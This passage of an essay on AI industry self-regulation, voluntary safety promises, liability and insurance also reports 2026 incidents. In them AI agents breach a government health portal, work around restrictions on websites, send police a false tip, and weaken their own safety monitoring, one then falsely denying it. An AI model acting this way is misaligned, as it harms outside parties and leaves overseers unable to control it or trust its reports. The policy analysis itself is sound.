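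Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the pressure to race, since it lets them excuse their own haste and argue against rules that would slow them down. But Han and colleagues point out that even a mistaken belief in a race can be dangerous, because companies that hold it will act as if they are racing.

The strongest reason to take the race between developers seriously is that AI now speeds up AI research. When a lead mostly brings customers, a careful rival can win them back with a better product the following year. But if the leader can also use its model to build the next one sooner, its lead can grow, and a rival that spends a few months on testing may never catch up.

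## Shared reputation, industry bodies and voluntary promises

Companies in a race might still hold one another to a minimum standard of safety if one company's accident would hurt them all. Russell expected this. He used the story of a robot that cooks the family cat to predict that one shocking accident would ruin the whole industry, and that companies that feared such an accident would police each other. The nuclear and chemical industries have both had accidents far worse than the one in Russell's story, and their industry bodies responded in very different ways.

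### The free-rider problem

When the public judges an industry as a whole, each company benefits from the others' spending on safety even if it spends nothing itself. Economists call a company a free rider if it takes this benefit without paying.

Suppose ten equally large companies sell AI agents. If any of them causes a serious accident, customers leave the whole industry and each company loses $1 billion. A company can spend $30 million a year on precautions that cut its chance of causing an accident by 1 percentage point. This saves the industry $100 million a year on average, but only $10 million goes to the company that pays. The table shows one company's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with what it would have if no company paid.

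| | The other nine pay | The other nine don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays | +70 | −20 |
| Company doesn't pay | +90 | 0 |

A company is $20 million better off if it doesn't pay for the precautions, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody takes the precautions, and each company misses a gain of $70 million. In general, if a precaution costs *c* and cuts the chance of an accident by *p*, and an accident costs each of *n* companies *L*, a company will pay only when *pL* > *c*, although the industry would gain whenever *npL* > *c*.

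An industry body could solve the problem by punishing members that don't pay. If its inspectors caught half of them, the fine would have to be more than $40 million. A very large company might pay without the threat of a fine. If it had 40 percent of the market, it would bear about $4 billion of the industry's $10 billion loss, so the precautions would save it $40 million a year. This is encouraging for AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

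Customers could also solve the problem by blaming the company responsible. If that company lost an extra $2.5 billion, the precautions would save it $35 million a year, more than they cost. In Russell's story, customers abandon every maker of domestic robots. That gives companies a reason to watch each other, but each has more reason to be careful itself when customers can tell it apart from its rivals.

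Even a body with rules can fail to change what its members do. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two further problems: adverse selection, in which careless companies join to benefit from the other members' reputation, and moral hazard, in which members adopt the rules on paper but don't follow them. Companies can also decline to join. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that these companies still get many of the benefits, such as the results of lobbying.

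### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. By the end of the year, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. According to an industry account published by the National Academies, a committee formed after the accident recommended the institute as a long-term solution to problems in how utilities ran their plants. No law or executive order required it, as the blogger Devanney notes, and the operators pay for it themselves.

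INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the teams' reports are confidential, but INPO can take an unsolved problem to the utility's board. Its pressure can lead to new management or even a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, but it had more authority after a review by senior executives.

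INPO also uses embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual session in which the utilities' chief executives see a ranking from the best performers to the worst.

The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered it a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' sense that any of them could suffer for another's mistake. Russell expected AI companies to feel the same way. But INPO also relied on the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, to close plants. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission then ordered a shutdown. Devanney adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

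The commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and there was no group of similar American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. So nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite polls showing that favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry. Russell was therefore right that one company can damage its rivals' reputations, but the industry stayed in business after an accident far worse than the one in his story.

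In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but each decided by how much and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

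King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least dangerous. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

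Members of Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than other companies, as one would expect if companies with more to lose are more willing to pay. They also polluted more than similar companies. After the programme began, members improved more slowly, relative to their branch of the industry, than non-members did. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement, and it was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record. None of their tests showed members improving faster.

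They also compared the years before and after the programme began. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points each group added to its yearly rate of cutting emissions from 1990.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Each company with its own record | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Between plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Each plant with its own record | 19.3 | 10.7 |

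The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. It may also have reduced accidents, which they did not measure. But membership was not a reliable sign of a cleaner company.

Researchers could discover this only because federal law made plants report their emissions. No law makes AI companies publish comparable figures on how often their models misbehave.

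The programme later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that Responsible Care now had a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. Basta, writing in the trade press, calls the later programme's compulsory compliance and auditing remarkable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King mentions a federal report that partly credits his research with Lenox for the improvement.

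### What AI's industry bodies can do

King and Lenox give several reasons why INPO worked better. It had fewer companies to manage, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also rely on a public regulator to punish a member that ignored it. King and Lenox conclude that an industry body probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no commercial interest in the result.

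The Partnership on AI, the consortium that Russell cited in 2019, is one of the two main industry bodies for AI companies. It has mostly published advice, including guidance on AI-generated media and releasing large models. It also helped start a public database of AI incidents. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

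The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical reports on managing severe risks, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous new abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not name the companies or say what kinds of incident they had discussed.

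Sharing this information is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. It also partly avoids the free-rider problem, since rivals may stop helping a company that contributes nothing. But the Forum has much less power over its members than INPO has over its own.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | America's nuclear operators | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | Six large American companies in 2024 |
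| Competition between members | Limited | Strong | Strong |
| Who checks members | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Each member checks itself | No inspections announced |
| Penalty for a bad record | A low ranking, pressure through the board, possibly a shutdown | Expulsion, never used | None announced |
| Public regulator | Can close a plant | Did not enforce the programme's rules | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model; the US has no dedicated agency |

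There is no public record of either AI body punishing a member over safety. Antitrust law makes such punishment harder, since it often limits how far competitors can penalise one another for breaking a joint agreement. The Forum's members could still invite outside inspectors and publish the inspectors' findings, which would give governments and customers the information to punish members themselves.

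### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 76 percent of the time, and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

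The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with evidence for 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing confidential information with the government. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting models from theft.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some scores are also too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they didn't make models that produce either. Still, the White House hadn't asked for proof or arranged any monitoring, so nobody outside the companies could be sure that a company that disclosed nothing was keeping its promises.

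The Forum's six members were the six highest scorers, averaging 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. The Forum may be partly responsible, since its reports help members comply. But its members also made most of the leading models, which the promises suited best. Four of them signed the promises in the same month they founded the Forum, so the members were probably more committed from the start.

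The next promises were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Four more companies joined later. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan, found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept their promises.

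METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had covered only AI on its devices, and six had published nothing, according to an earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Two of those six, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in mid-2026.

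A company could keep the promise by publishing a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Low scores were to be expected, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, so most could have done much better without inventing anything. Many of the companies wrote only that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, which makes it almost impossible to show that they broke their word.

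The latest *AI Safety Index*, from July 2026, covers conduct more broadly, assessing nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. Seven experts, including Russell, graded the companies on evidence available by 3 June, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). No company did better than a C+, and the best grade for preparing for existential risks was a D+.

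| Company | White House promises with public evidence | Seoul framework | *AI Safety Index* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | 2.28 (C) |
| Google | 77% | Published | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 73% | Published | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Published | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Published | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Promised, not published | 0.88 (D−) |
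| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Promised, not published | 0.33 (F) |

The Index depends on the reviewers' judgement and on what companies choose to reveal. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and two of the Index's indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. The ranking is still believable because it broadly matches the other studies' findings about which companies do more.

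The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index partly to create reputational pressure that counteracts the pressure to put profit first. So far the effect seems small. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the grades of the top three did not improve.

### How companies loosened their promises

The most important safety promise a developer can make is to stop when it can't control the danger. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), collected in AGORA, companies promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep the risks below their own limits. They could also change their approach as long as they explained why in public.

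In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The clause has some logic, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company protects fewer people by refusing the same request.

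Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version turned several such commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic did not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would lead the field, and the world could be less safe. The new policy also promised more outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, so it was not weaker in every respect.

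The Index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from their pause commitments too. One reviewer thought Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another concern was that companies now excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't have them. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. One careless company can lower the standard for all of them if each may relax a safeguard after a rival does.

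A conditional promise can help keep rivals careful in a race with many rounds, but it has to be firm as long as the rivals behave. "We will keep this safeguard while you keep yours" gives a rival a reason to be careful. A promise to consider a pause gives it very little reason, because the rival can't tell what would lead to one.

Anthropic lost some goodwill over its decision. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February decision on pauses. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker,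 and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The charge about racing is fair as a description, since Anthropic does build what it warns against. Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on what its rivals would do if it stopped, and the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, probably disagree about that. The charge about the pause is harder to answer. A promise to stop alone is valuable because it still applies when rivals carry on, and Anthropic gave it up for exactly that case. Anthropic did delay training its next model the same month, but the delay was voluntary and the company could reverse it.

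The statement also shows a weakness in using reputation to enforce safety. It singled out the company with the highest grade in the Index, while xAI, which failed, had less reputation to lose. If critics are hardest on companies that break ambitious promises, a cautious legal department will recommend modest ones.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 tested Russell's prediction about accidents. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct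 effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, which makes the delay less surprising.

A few days after Fortune's report, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

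On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

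These incidents made headlines around the world, like the cat in Russell's story, but customers did not leave. The table compares the industry before and after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It draws on the companies' announcements and Anthropic's securities filing.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users | More than 800 million, ChatGPT only (October 2025) | 1.2 billion, all products (September 2026) |
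| Monthly users of Google's Gemini app | 650 million (autumn 2025) | More than 1 billion (October 2026) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | About $11.6 billion (April to June 2026) | $17 billion (July to September 2026) |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue, mostly from data-centre chips | $57 billion (autumn 2025) | $115.8 billion (autumn 2026) |

Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Some customers may have left because of safety, but the company also had to switch off its best models for several weeks from mid-June, and 47 percent in three months is still fast growth. On 26 October, 17 days after reporting Claude's unintended actions, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Investors also kept lending to the largest cloud companies, which in late November were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according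 to Reuters, although the Bank of England was worried about the borrowing.

Most of these figures come from before or shortly after the October disclosures, so a slower loss of trust might not show up yet. We also can't tell from them how much faster the companies would have grown without the incidents. But Russell predicted that an industry would collapse within hours, and nothing like that happened.

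The incidents might be a poor test because they did little harm to customers. An agent that breaks into a government portal is alarming, but it doesn't give someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails much reason to stop. But chatbots have faced more serious accusations. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which families claim that chatbots encouraged or affirmed their relatives' self-harm before they died by suicide. The industry has kept growing despite these lawsuits. Character.AI, a companion service that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, went bankrupt in October 2026, but its failure did not spread to companies with larger and more varied businesses.

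Governments reacted more strongly than customers. Australia began planning tighter rules. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report that President Trump's new AI task force ordered work on an incident-reporting system, and that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Companies also took some precautions. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

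Developers have responded to accidents, but there is little sign that they discipline one another. No industry body announced a penalty for the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach. When employees and executives from rival companies acted together that summer, they asked the government for help.

A much worse accident might still produce an AI version of INPO. American utilities and chemical companies organised themselves only after a disaster, and the chemical companies took almost five years. Russell, however, was counting on the fear of an accident to make companies act before one happened. The timing matters most for the accidents he worries about, because nobody would survive to learn from them.

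## Liability and insurance

AI companies have not punished one another for accidents, but courts can make them pay for the harm they cause. This legal duty, called liability, also covers harm to people who never bought the product. According to Stellar Moments, Russell said in January 2026 that economists at Berkeley consider liability "probably the most powerful lever" for changing what AI companies do. He expects companies that fear lawsuits to buy insurance, and insurers to demand safer practices in return.

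He said the two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $80 billion. Most of that came from airlines cancelling orders rather than from court cases, so the example is weaker evidence for liability than it looks.

### How liability puts a price on harm

In this hypothetical example, an accident would do $100 million of harm to strangers, and a company can spend money on precautions to make it less likely.

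| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 6% | $6 million | $7 million |
| $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| $3 million | 3.2% | $3.2 million | $6.2 million |

Without liability, the company has no financial reason to spend anything. If it has to pay for the harm, it spends $2 million. The second million saves $2 million in expected damages, but a third would save only $0.8 million. The general rule is to keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected damages. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes the total cost as:

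*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm, the expected total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. This is lowest where −*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1. A company that pays for all the harm bears this whole cost, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the usual rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. If the court's standard is $2 million of care, the company in the example spends $2 million under either rule.

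*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that strict liability and negligence have different effects on whether the company sells the product at all. Suppose the product is worth $5 million before subtracting $2 million for care and $4 million in accident losses. Society would be better off without it. Under strict liability the company would have to pay both costs, so it drops the product. Under negligence it pays only for care, leaves the victims to bear the accident losses, and makes a profit of $3 million.

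Under current American law, a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building an AI system doesn't count as one. This is a serious weakness, because the most important decision may be whether to build or release a model. When nobody knows how to make a model safe, there may be no such precaution to identify. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts or legislatures apply strict liability to advanced AI systems that developers can't predict or control. Courts already apply it to a few activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives.

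Strict liability would probably bring more lawsuits, and lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. That expense is worthwhile only if the threat of liability makes companies more careful, since ordinary insurance can compensate victims at lower cost.

### When liability works better than regulation

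Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four conditions that determine which approach is better.

| Condition | Liability works better if | Regulation works better if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than officials | Officials know more than companies |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what they own |
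| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims nearly always sue | Companies often escape |
| Cost of running the system | Occasional lawsuits cost less than constant supervision | Supervision costs less than lawsuits |

Liability is well suited to harms such as a coding agent deleting a business's files. The developer knows more about the agent than any official does and can afford the damages, and the victim knows whose product it was. In a catastrophe, the developer would still know more, but it might be unable to pay, and there might be nobody left to sue it. Both possibilities are strong reasons to regulate, even if officials know less than they would like.

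Shavell's 1983 model shows why governments should usually combine safety regulation with liability. A regulator that can't tell which companies are the most dangerous has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lenient for the most dangerous. Liability gives the dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower one. But if companies rarely face lawsuits, or can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation.

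Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability to govern the most capable AI models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in Lawfare that it should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk. Weil is right about the problem, but on Shavell's conditions his opponents have the better argument about catastrophes, unless someone finds a way to make companies pay for disasters they can't afford.

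### Disasters too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. In another invented example, a developer could spend $2 billion on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The expected saving for society is:

(0.01 − 0.001) × $500 billion = $4.5 billion

The safeguard is clearly worth buying. But suppose the developer can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its own expected saving is only:

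(0.01 − 0.001) × $50 billion = $0.45 billion

The developer therefore doesn't buy the safeguard, even if the courts work perfectly. It would need to have at least $222 billion to lose for the safeguard to pay for itself. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company also has no financial reason to avoid making a disaster worse once the damages would already bankrupt it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether leading developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while small companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might manage if their investors kept supporting them. Trout used figures from mid-2025, and Anthropic has grown enormously since then. But it made an operating loss in the third quarter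 of 2026 and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

Trout concludes that the race between developers does more than limited assets to make the largest ones careless. That may be true for a $20 billion accident, but few companies could pay for even half of a $500 billion one. Commercial insurance wouldn't be enough to fix this. If the developer in the example bought $20 billion of cover at a price that reflected its risk, its expected saving from the safeguard would rise from $0.45 billion to $0.63 billion, still far below the safeguard's cost.

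### Harms that courts miss

Companies also escape paying for much smaller harms. In the first example, suppose victims win compensation only 40 percent of the time. The company then spends $1 million on care instead of $2 million, because the second million saves it only $0.8 million. A court could correct this by multiplying damages by 1/0.4, or 2.5, in the cases that victims win. But the court would have to know how many other victims had lost or never sued.

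Some victims can't prove who harmed them. If a criminal used three chatbots and a search engine to plan an attack, it would be hard to show that any one of them made the difference. Others lose because they accepted a contract that limits the company's liability. Russell complained that a Microsoft licence limits it to $5. Such a contract doesn't bind people who never accepted it, so a stranger injured by the product can have a stronger claim than a customer.

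Delay weakens the incentive too. A company that expects a 15 percent annual return would treat a $1 billion payment due in ten years as a cost of about $250 million today. The managers who took the risk may also have left by then.

Harm spread thinly across many people may never reach a court. If a system costs 10 million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, can solve that problem when the victims are easy to identify, but they don't help much when AI-generated misinformation affects an election. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that claims in such cases are unlikely to succeed. He adds that liability has little influence on governments, and that courts may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few local assets.

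No court can compensate people for human extinction, or for a disaster that destroys the legal system. These are the outcomes that worry Russell most, and developers would never have to pay ordinary damages for them.

### Charging for disasters before they happen

Weil would make developers pay for such disasters in advance through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and several fall ill and sue. The harm is small enough for a court to handle, but it shows that the developer released a system it didn't control. Weil would make the developer pay for the patients' injuries and for the risk of something much worse.

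*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his formula for each victim's award:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages. *C*ₚ / *C*ₜ is this victim's share of the expected harm that courts can compensate. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *E*ₐ is the average for all such injuries. A victim therefore receives more if the injury is closely related to the risk of catastrophe.

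In the $500 billion example, the developer could not pay $450 billion of the damage. At a yearly chance of 1 percent, *N* is $4.5 billion. If ten victims suffer equal and equally relevant injuries, each receives $450 million in punitive damages. With the safeguard, *N* would have been $0.45 billion, so buying it saves the developer $4.05 billion in punitive damages and $0.45 billion in ordinary ones. The total saving of $4.5 billion equals society's gain, so the developer buys the safeguard.

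Punitive damages work here only if a smaller accident happens first, and the calculation assumes that one certainly will. If the chance were 5 percent a year, the total award would have to be $90 billion for the developer to pay the same amount on average, but it can pay only $50 billion. When smaller accidents are rare, the necessary award is therefore again more than the developer can pay, which is the problem punitive damages were meant to solve. Weil acknowledges that his framework works poorly in such cases.

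Even tiny risks can lead to enormous damages awards. Weil suggests that a developer whose system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction should pay a millionth of the value of what would be lost. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use, the developer would owe $80 billion.

Trout (2024) raises several objections to Weil's formula in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but Weil's formula would make them 45 times the compensation if the ten victims' injuries came to $100 million. Judges and juries would also produce wildly different estimates of *N*, and companies might decide to spend money on good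 lawyers instead of safety.

Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula partly addresses this, because reducing the small harms doesn't reduce *N*. But a developer that eliminated the small harms completely would face no lawsuits, and the public would lose the warnings those accidents provide.

Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. In the example, the safeguard would cut the fee from $4.5 billion to $0.45 billion, even if no one had been hurt yet. The fee would depend on guesses as much as Weil's damages do, but a regular survey of experts should be more consistent than a series of juries. Weil still supported punitive damages in 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), which advertised a talk by him that February.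 He would combine them with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

### How insurers can make companies safer

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge more if the company is careless, require particular safeguards or refuse coverage. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell shows that the problem disappears if the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the price accordingly. An insurer that can't see this usually leaves the company to pay part of any loss.

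Russell's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories. Early electrical wiring and appliances caused many fires, and insurers paid for the damage. They supported the laboratory, which was founded in Chicago in 1894, tested electrical products and published safety standards. Manufacturers wanted its approval because insurers and building inspectors looked for it. The organisation still certifies products.

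AI is harder to certify than a lamp, which nobody spends the evening trying to persuade to start a fire.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison because its worst accidents are rare and extremely expensive. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 partly because American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance. The act made insurance compulsory and limited operators' liability. Insurers formed a joint organisation, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those with problems.

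These insurers judged the danger better than the government did. Trout's 2025 paper cites a study which found that their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Researchers later found that the insurers' figure was closer to the actual rate.

The insurers still didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Afterwards, the operators created a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It covers only members of INPO, the operators' inspection body, and considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums.

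The act now provides three layers of cover, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests this structure as a model for AI catastrophes. Private insurers pay about the first $500 million, all the operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The first two layers are small compared with the cost of a severe accident. The 2011 Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion.

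Government cover can leave taxpayers with most of the loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that it may "[socialize] losses while leaving profits privatized". Charging developers a fee that reflects their risk would reduce this problem, but American nuclear operators paid the government according to the size of their reactors, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a reactor of the same size. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the nuclear precedent for AI but doesn't think insurance can fully replace regulation.

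### The case for compulsory cover

In his December 2025 paper, Trout asks when insurance makes companies more careful on balance. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but he readily says when insurance fails. He finds that insurance helps most with rare, severe accidents that hurt people who aren't customers, because market pressure to prevent them is weak. Evidence on pollution supports this. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against severe accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, has tended to make them safer.

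Trout also expects better results when liability law is clear and strict. Under a vague negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping its customers win lawsuits, even by hiding damaging information. The type of insurer also matters, because a specialist can afford to hire experts on one industry, and an insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit of the safety research it pays for.

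He compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory.

| | Weaker version | Trout's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few leading developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | At least about $2 billion |
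| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Financially strong insurers, but not one that a single developer owns |
| Likely result | Insurers wait for claims and then adjust their prices | A specialist insurer studies the danger in advance |

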